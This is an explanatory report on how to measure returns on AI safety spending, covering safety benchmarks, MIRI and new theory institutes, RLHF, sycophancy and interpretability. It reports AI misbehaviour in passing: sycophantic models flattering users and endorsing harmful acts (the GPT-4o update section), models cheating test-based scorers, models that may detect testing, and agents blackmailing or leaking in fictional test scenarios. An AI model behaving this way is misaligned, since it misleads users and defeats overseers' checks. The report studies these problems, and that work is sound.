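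Suppose a grant pays for a training method that halves how often a hint makes the larger model change a correct answer, from 10% to 5%. The model's score rises to 88%. The method worked as intended, but the 4.5 points it added would be hard to notice on a chart of scores by year next to the 26 points that came from scale. A better test would first present each question several times without the hint, to identify those the model reliably answers correctly, and then measure how often the hint changes those answers. The result would be 10% for both models before the new training and 5% for the larger one after it.

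### Objections to the correlation test

A property can be closely tied to capability and still matter. A model that gives fewer false medical answers will harm fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on faults that larger models won't fix anyway. That is a judgement about what further research would add, and it could be wrong if the improvement stops or comes too late.

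The correlation also doesn't establish causation. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case the benefits of that training would look like effects of capability. Results for base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots, count against this explanation for at least two benchmarks. Among base models, capability still correlated with TruthfulQA scores at 0.70 and with MT-Bench scores at 0.64.

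A low correlation with capability also does not make a benchmark important. Ranking models by the number of vowels in their names would probably produce a correlation near zero, but it would not measure safety. Ren and colleagues concede this point. A strongly negative correlation needs careful interpretation too. WMDP is tied to capability at least as closely as ETHICS is, but because its correlation is negative, a company cannot improve its score just by building a larger model. This makes the benchmark useful for testing methods that remove dangerous knowledge, but much less useful for deciding which of two companies has worked harder on safety.

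The sample was also small and is now old. All 26 chat models were openly downloadable and dated from 2024 or earlier, and eight were different sizes of the same Qwen model. Even if the models had been independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 across 26 models would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.68. The study's classification of benchmarks near the 0.40 cutoff is therefore unreliable, though the correlations around 0.8 are much more reliable.

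### Newer models and more benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. On one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each record is unsafe. The benchmark's headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues scored the same answers only on how often a model correctly judged harmless records safe, the correlation fell to 0.16.

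A worse defect of the headline score is that a program can beat some real models without distinguishing safe behaviour from unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 real models.

Their work also shows that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did well at recognising harmless records tended to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation of −0.64 looked like a real trade-off, but it shrank to 0.02 when the sample grew to 18 models.

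Tests of behaviour still seem to measure something other than capability. In fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge behaved somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation (0.10) between general ability and safety. It measured ability by ratings from LMArena, a site where the public votes on which of two answers is better. Ren and colleagues had included the same site, under an earlier name, among their alignment benchmarks. A benchmark once used to measure alignment was therefore being used to measure capability, roughly as *Safetywashing* had predicted.

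*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order, and did not recompute the single capability score. Agreement among safety benchmarks was often weak. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed better than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, much as Ren and colleagues had found two years earlier. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release new models.

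Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove a benchmark is bad, since "safety" and "bias" each cover many things and two good tests might measure different ones. Still, a funder's grant may improve one safety score and leave another with the same name unchanged, and nobody has established which score to trust.

### Measures that could show a return

The simplest usable measure compares the same model with and without a new method. General capability then can't explain the difference unless the method changes capability, so researchers should also report ordinary test scores. Ren and colleagues doubt that this convention would last once a benchmark became popular. They point out that early work on image recognition adjusted robustness scores for general accuracy, but later work stopped. Building the adjustment into the score would be safer, as in the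 honesty test that counts only questions whose answers the model knows.

The test must also include cases where the cautious answer is wrong. Otherwise a model can score well by calling everything unsafe or refusing every request. Different tests of the same behaviour should also broadly agree after adjusting for general capability. In one encouraging example, Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge and found that scores on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models resist attempts to talk them into harmful answers. With only 19 models, the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97, but a safety benchmark needs this kind of evidence before anyone uses it to judge a grant.

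Outsiders should then check the result on new tasks. Even these tests may mislead if a model can detect that it is being tested, so companies would also need to publish what happens in ordinary use, such as how many times per million tasks an agent does something its user has forbidden. A raw count of incidents would be a poor measure because it rises as more people use the product and give it harder work.

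None of these measures shows counterfactual impact. A funder can estimate it by comparing the projects it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. Suppose a foundation scores 200 proposals, funds the best 100, and three years later compares the 20 just above the line with the 20 just below. If outsiders have confirmed the results of eight of the funded projects and six of the rejected ones, those 20 grants bought about two extra confirmed results, and dividing their total cost by two gives the cost of each. With so few projects, the difference could easily be luck, and some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, which makes the grants look less useful than they were. But unlike a count of papers, the comparison estimates what the next grant would buy.

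## Theoretical alignment research from MIRI to the new institutes

Theoretical alignment research produces definitions and proofs, so benchmark scores are of little use for judging it. The longest-running attempt is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI spent years on mathematics that it hoped would help make smarter-than-human AI safe, then lost hope that humanity would solve the problem in time and turned to public advocacy. One of its main funders was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2026 committed $170 million to two new institutes for theoretical work.

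### What MIRI's funders paid for

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date and planned to double its research team, with help from a $300,000 donation by Blake Borgeson.

Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It found the work especially hard to evaluate, so its staff arranged reviews of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five were in agent foundations, the study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers thought this programme had less potential to reduce risk than other research. They also agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative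 AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early, might improve its research and could bring more researchers into the field.

The next grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), was larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists another $2,652,500 over two years. The three grants total $6.9 million. MIRI also had other donors, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts its yearly expenses between 2019 and 2023 at $5.4 million to $7.7 million, with the peak in 2020. MIRI therefore spent between $29 million and $36 million over those five years.

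### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, dates from 2016. MIRI described it as a way to give mathematical conjectures reasonable probabilities faster than anyone can prove or disprove them. The ordinary rules of probability require every provable statement to have a probability of 1, so a reasoner who obeyed them would already have to know every theorem. Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and three colleagues looked for rules that a reasoner with limited time could follow.

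They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price, between $0 and $1, serves as its probability. The construction has five parts:

1. A theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list each day. It reaches every theorem eventually, but some take an extremely long time.
2. Traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any reasonably fast computer program that chooses its trades by looking at the prices.
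3. A trader beats the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none. The aim is to find prices that no trader can beat.
4. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders on a list of all of them, caps what each can lose, and merges their trades into those of one large trader, giving each a small fixed weight.
5. The algorithm then sets prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the trades change continuously as prices change. The permitted gain shrinks every day, so that all the days together never add up to more than $1.

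If a single trader could win without limit, the merged trader would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and the other traders' losses are capped. But the merged trader can never gain more than $1, so no single trader can win without limit.

Suppose a simple pattern generates an endless series of true statements, each of which takes years to prove, and the market keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A program that spotted the pattern could buy a share in each statement, wait for the proof and make 40 cents each time, forever. The construction rules out such endless profit, so the prices must rise towards $1, and they can do so long before the proofs arrive. If no fast program can predict remote digits of pi better than chance, the price of a share in "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

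Logical induction is easier to validate than most alignment research because anyone with the training can check the proof. Its counterfactual impact was probably also high, since few other organisations were funding such work. But it was not adopted, because the algorithm is much too slow to use and its guarantee holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. It also describes how to reason well about mathematics, which is very different from making a language model do what its users intend.

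### Why MIRI stopped

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research and kept most of it private. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed, because neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, then the executive director, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. That judgment did not cover MIRI's earlier work on logical induction. Outsiders can do little to check the judgment, since they never saw most of the research.

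The larger change came in 2024, when MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, though it continued some technical research (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). MIRI had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, stated that the objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. By September 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI was collecting pledges for a march on Washington that would take place if 100,000 people signed.

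The history fits the view that MIRI chose the wrong programme. Ten years after the advisers' warning, the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning, and agent foundations has had little visible effect on how companies train them. But MIRI changed direction in 2017, and its second attempt failed too. This is weak evidence that the problem itself is hard, because the same leaders chose both programmes.

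Lack of money explains less, since MIRI abandoned its second programme in the year it spent the most, and at the end of 2024 it still had reserves for about two years, according to MIRI (2024). The reason it gave was closer to a lack of time. Ten times the budget might have helped if it had paid for ten different programmes under different leaders, but there is little sign that a larger version of the same programme would have done better.

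### Sixty projects at once

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Governments, companies and philanthropists had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101. AISI funded about one application in 13, which suggests that money is scarcer than willing researchers, though writing an application is easier than doing useful work. AISI could learn a lot about what its grants added by following up the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down.

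The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada's contribution pays for four projects at $165,000 each for a year. Much of the work starts from mathematics or economics, though not all of it is theoretical. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Their alternative follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this helps them steer a model away from misaligned solutions. One open problem in the UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* is how to estimate the chance of a dangerous behaviour that is too rare to turn up in testing.

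OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the dominant methods may not scale as expected, in which case the world will need outside researchers who have been working on something else. This is a good reason to fund work that a company would not do itself, and the grants are therefore more likely to add something than a subsidy for methods that companies already use.

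In August 2026, the project's website listed no findings from the first round, which was then six months old. AISI had promised a second round for that summer, as had the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But by August, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar programme was "unlikely" that year, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. AISI says it wants to promote AI that is "safe, reliable, and beneficial to society". That goal is too broad to test, so each team has to define success for itself.

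AISI gave no reason for dropping the second round. Several members of the team that ran the project were leaving to start a new organisation, which may have contributed.

### Why Resolution wants theory and automation together

Resolution is a non-profit that began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It combines researchers from AISI's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

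The grant is at least four times what MIRI spent between 2019 and 2023. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016 the same funder arranged reviews of five papers before making a $500,000 grant. Speed has some value if superintelligence may be only a few years away, and Irving had a strong record in practical AI, having helped develop the main method of training models on human feedback. But six weeks leaves little time for outside experts to examine a research plan that covers several branches of mathematics.

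Resolution argues that most alignment work at AI companies is reactive, because developers find methods that work without learning when they will fail. Its founders want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to long tasks that people cannot easily supervise, and they want those reasons before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

One such reason might be a proof that, with enough training and data, debate between AI systems makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then make actual training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible. It does not expect a proof for real neural networks. Logical induction also came with a guarantee about what happens eventually, and it went unused, so a sceptic could fairly expect the same of the new proofs. Resolution is at least starting from methods that a company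 could apply to a language model. Its founders accept that no theory non-profit has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier, and they blame this partly on small groups being unable to afford the engineering.

The founders also pair theory with research by AI agents, because theory helps to check the agents' work. Agents can now run experiments and do some original mathematics, but they make mistakes that are hard to spot, and a thousand automated papers would be of little use if nobody could tell which were right. If a theory predicts how a model will behave after a change in training, an experiment can test the prediction. The founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and a proof can expose a bad idea before anyone runs the experiment.

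MIRI's theorem was correct but of little use to developers, so checking the proof would not have helped. Experiments on real models might have revealed the problem sooner. The founders concede that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that models are still worse than the best researchers at this kind of judgement, and that automation may not work in time.

Resolution would consider itself successful if it either provided well-founded confidence that alignment will work or found evidence that it is very hard. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could publicise bad news. A proven obstacle could be very valuable if it persuaded governments or companies to slow down, but an organisation that can report either outcome as a success needs some other way to recognise failure. Resolution's plan to raise larger sums only after showing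 that partly automated theory works comes closest to providing one. When it announced the grant, a month after its launch, it had reported no research results.

The founders were already working on alignment, so at first the money mostly moves people between employers. It also buys computing power and lets researchers from different specialities work together. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may hire some away from other groups, and it does not plan to train beginners.

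### Bringing in mathematicians

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is more likely to add people to the field. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman first announced he was joining OpenAI, but in September founded MAISI instead with Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind logical induction. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models. This is close to Wentworth's recommendation that the field recruit people with much stronger technical training.

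Coefficient Giving supplied MAISI's first $10 million, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. MAISI hopes to have between 30 and 100 people by September 2027. The money comes to about $333,000 each for 30 people but only $100,000 each for 100, so MAISI is looking for more donors. If most of the visitors go home after a semester without producing anything, the loss will be small compared with Resolution's budget. If a few stay, the field will gain researchers it probably would not have had otherwise.

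The first research semester starts in January 2027, so there are no results to judge. MAISI's stated goal is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks. Tsimerman says nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* quotes him as saying MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped". When speed requires it, the institute will publish lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review. Readers can still check a proof in a blog post, but checking whether it applies to a real model is harder. Open Philanthropy struggled to assess the value of MIRI's work even with expert reviewers.

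Another new institute, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives a more detailed account of what progress would look like. It counts rigorous definitions of safety, proofs of what is impossible, mechanisms with guarantees, and working demonstrations in real systems. Its founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who take their own field as the model. People once designed codes by trial and error and patched them when someone broke them. Then researchers defined what "secure" meant and built systems that met the definition, under stated assumptions.

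The comparison is encouraging because cryptography turned abstract theory into everyday technology. But cryptographers can prove things about a code because they designed it. Nobody designs the algorithm that a neural network learns, so a similar guarantee for AI would have to come from how developers train the model or from the controls they place around it.

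## Training models on human feedback

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more than any other product of alignment research, though it comes with no proof about how neural networks learn. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write down a rule for producing one, such as summarising an article.

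### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They then take three steps:

1. People see several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. They adjust it until its scores predict people's choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from where it began.

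In the second step, the gap between two scores stands for a prediction. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores predict an even split. Training minimises the preference loss

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

averaged over all the comparisons, where r_w is the score of the answer that the person chose and r_l is the score of the one they rejected.

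Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A explains that it isn't, and answer B invents a reason. 75 out of 100 people prefer A. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the average loss is 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model scores A 1.1 higher than B, which means it predicts that 75% of people will choose A. If it scores A 3 higher, it predicts 95%, and the loss rises to 0.80 because the prediction is overconfident.

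In the third step, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the language model before this step and π is the model during training. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved, as the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the model begins by giving answer A 25% of the time. Let A score 1.1, B score 0 and β equal 1. A model that doesn't change has an average score of 0.27 and no penalty. One that always gives A scores 1.1 but has a penalty of 1.39, for a total of −0.29. The highest possible total is 0.41, which the model reaches by giving A half the time. In general, this training multiplies the odds of A by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Here that is a factor of 3. Halving β to 0.5 multiplies the odds by 9, so the model gives A 75%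 of the time, and a β of 0.25 raises that to 96%. A weaker penalty therefore lets the model improve more when the reward model is good, but it also does more damage when the reward model is wrong.

### An hour of comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that people could train a modern system this way at a practical cost. Contractors, and for a few tasks the researchers, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, without a formula defining a backflip.

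Systems of this kind needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to score directly. Training a reward model cut the amount of human feedback by a factor of about 1,000. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, excluding the researchers' salaries.

The researchers could also check the results against something other than human opinion, because the robot tasks and games had built-in scores, which they hid from the system during training. On eight robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. The Atari results were more mixed, and on one game, Qbert, the system trained by people never got past the first level.

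One failure in the game of Pong foreshadowed later problems. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The early comparisons had captured only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

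### A small model that people preferred

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model when it was released. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of OpenAI's models. The training data included about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with rankings. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs to compare.

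The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in several sizes. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The computing cost was small:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
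|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 on text | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating model answers (175 billion parameters) | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning (175 billion parameters) | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They gave no dollar figure for contractors or staff, but said the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

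Giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen set of examples to follow achieved some of the improvement at lower cost, reducing InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. But contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only to imitate example answers. That comparison isolates the effect of training on human preferences, which was large.

The checks were good by the standards of the field. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training, and a separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who had. But both groups judged answers by how good they looked, which is what the training had optimised. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote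 about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no fewer without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. The training had made the model much better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

Training on human feedback also made the model worse at several standard tests, a drop that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the reinforcement learning reversed most of the drop. This probably helped adoption, since a company has little reason to use a safety method that makes its product less capable.

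InstructGPT is the clearest early case of modest spending having a large measured effect. It shows the average return on that spending, but not how much another 33,000 rankings would have added. The measured effect was also on how well a model served OpenAI's customers, not on the chance of a catastrophe.

### Whether the method sped up the industry

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Critics who worry about advanced AI argued that a method developed as safety research had mainly made language models good enough to sell, and so had brought dangerous systems closer.

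Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that the method mattered much less commercially than critics thought. He thought that training models to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free and convenient chat window, and to the public not having noticed how good models had already become. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on language models as well as RLHF, had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. He also argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate their models for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

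In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the main critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano objected at first, but the two were using different definitions, and he accepted the figure as an increase of 2% to 5% in a worldwide total of $200 billion to $500 billion. They still disagreed about how far the release had brought advanced AI forward. Christiano thought it was one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was closer to eight to sixteen and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

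Christiano and the critic both had poor evidence. OpenAI had released one model, text-davinci-002, that had learned from highly rated answers without a reward model, and then text-davinci-003, which had gone through full RLHF. Christiano called the difference real but modest, though the two models may have differed in other ways. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly enough to look commercially unviable. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over pure imitation suggests that Christiano understated what RLHF does for users, but it doesn't measure how much of the public's excitement depended on RLHF.

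Another participant in the discussion presented Christiano with a dilemma: if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano answered that getting a method sooner is worth something, as it is in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He argued that researchers needed a basic working method before they could study its failures, and that more ambitious proposals, including debate between AI systems, use the same components.

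His strongest concession was that he had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in size. Most of the research that was meant to build on RLHF did not work well on GPT-3, so developing RLHF before companies needed it helped the field less than he had hoped. If he is right that companies would have developed RLHF within a few years anyway, the early work gave researchers a head start, but they couldn't use much of it.

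### Models that agree too readily

InstructGPT had trouble with questions that contained false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that there was no clear reason, followed by several theories, including one that the sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such questions.

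Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is more directly connected to human feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proved that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeable answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. A slight bias can be enough. Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and 55% of people prefer an answer that invents a reason for this over one that corrects it. The reward model learns to score the invented reason 0.2 higher. If the language model initially gave each answer half the time, and β is 0.1, it ends up agreeing with the user 88% of the time. Prior knowledge offers some protection, since a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7%.

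OpenAI found out how this works in a real product when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one exchange described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

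According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. A trial that measures what users like could hardly have detected that the model pleased them too much.

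OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release checks and said that behaviour problems could block a launch, but the wider problem remains. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues that tested 11 models, including the later GPT-5. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases drawn from 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging signatures. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of a user who kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour for fun, which some models described as setting a boundary.

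Forum members can be wrong, and these results don't compare models before and after RLHF, so they can't show how much of the sycophancy RLHF caused. The study's experiments on people are more worrying, because they suggest the market may not fix the problem. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, yet they preferred such models and trusted them more. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the harmful feature "also drives engagement".

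*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a person's choice between two answers doesn't show whether they picked the better one or merely the more agreeable one. More data of this kind would indeed reproduce the bias more precisely. But developers can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the Great Wall example, it would be 0.2, which exactly cancels the bias. To apply the penalty, developers need a way to tell when a user's belief is false, which is easy for the Great Wall but hard for a quarrel between friends. Extra money could therefore still achieve something if it funded research on better rewards rather than more comparisons.

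### Human feedback in current training

RLHF is now one part of a larger process. OpenAI said in 2025 that it first trains a model on good answers by people or other models, then uses several rewards at once for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and popular with users. It did not publish the weight of each reward. For mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can supply the reward without human ratings, but METR's tests showed that models also learn to cheat such scorers.

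In 2026 Shapira and colleagues still called the preference loss standard in modern training, but the papers they cite for this date from 2022 or earlier. Companies disclose too little to show how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human comparisons. Human judgement is hardest to replace on tasks where no program can check the answer, and it is least reliable when people can't tell whether an answer is good. In 2023 Christiano gave this difficulty as one reason to expect simple versions of the method to run into trouble, and perhaps fail completely, as AI systems became more powerful.

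## Mechanistic interpretability: what was spent and what was found

Human feedback trains a model on how its answers look, but doesn't show how the model produced them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which many layers then change in turn. The last layer turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Researchers with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but they don't know in advance what any of them means.

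### What went in

*Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, April 2024) estimated that the world had perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's team held 17 of them, after hiring 10 people during 2023. According to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (Anthropic, 2024), the team had 18 members by June 2024 and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers. Anthropic's main interpretability paper of 2025 had 27 authors and its main one of July 2026 had 16, but author lists are a poor guide to team size.

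Anthropic's June post gives no figures for salaries or computing. If each position cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year, including computing, the whole field cost $25 million to $50 million in 2024. The assumed cost per position could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Investors have since put in much more. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from a group that included Anthropic, according to Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised it. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Together, the two rounds are at least four times the whole field's estimated spending in 2024, though Goodfire will spend the money over several years and some of it will go on products. The full total since 2020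 would be higher than these sums because it would also include Google DeepMind's team, philanthropic grants and university research.

### Circuits and overloaded neurons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the parts of neural networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published work on circuits in networks that recognise images. A neuron in such a network is a single number that rises when some pattern is present, and the weight of a connection sets how strongly one neuron raises or lowers another. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that carries out a recognisable step. For example, neurons that respond to wheels and windows can feed a neuron that responds to cars. Researchers can check such an explanation by using the weights to predict how the car neuron will react, then testing the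 prediction.

This works badly when one neuron has several unrelated meanings. If a neuron responds to both cars and dogs, its weights don't show which of the two a later neuron is using. Most neurons in language models are like this, and researchers call them polysemantic.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, offered an explanation. A feature is a pattern that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network can store more features than it has neurons if it lets them overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in tiny networks, which had to squeeze n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then restore them:

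h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, h is the compressed version and y is the attempt to restore x. W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between y and x.

Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, and b is zero. Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network can best represent all three features by placing them 120 degrees apart. Reading back any one feature then also picks up −0.5 times each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

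| Strengths going in | After decompression | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
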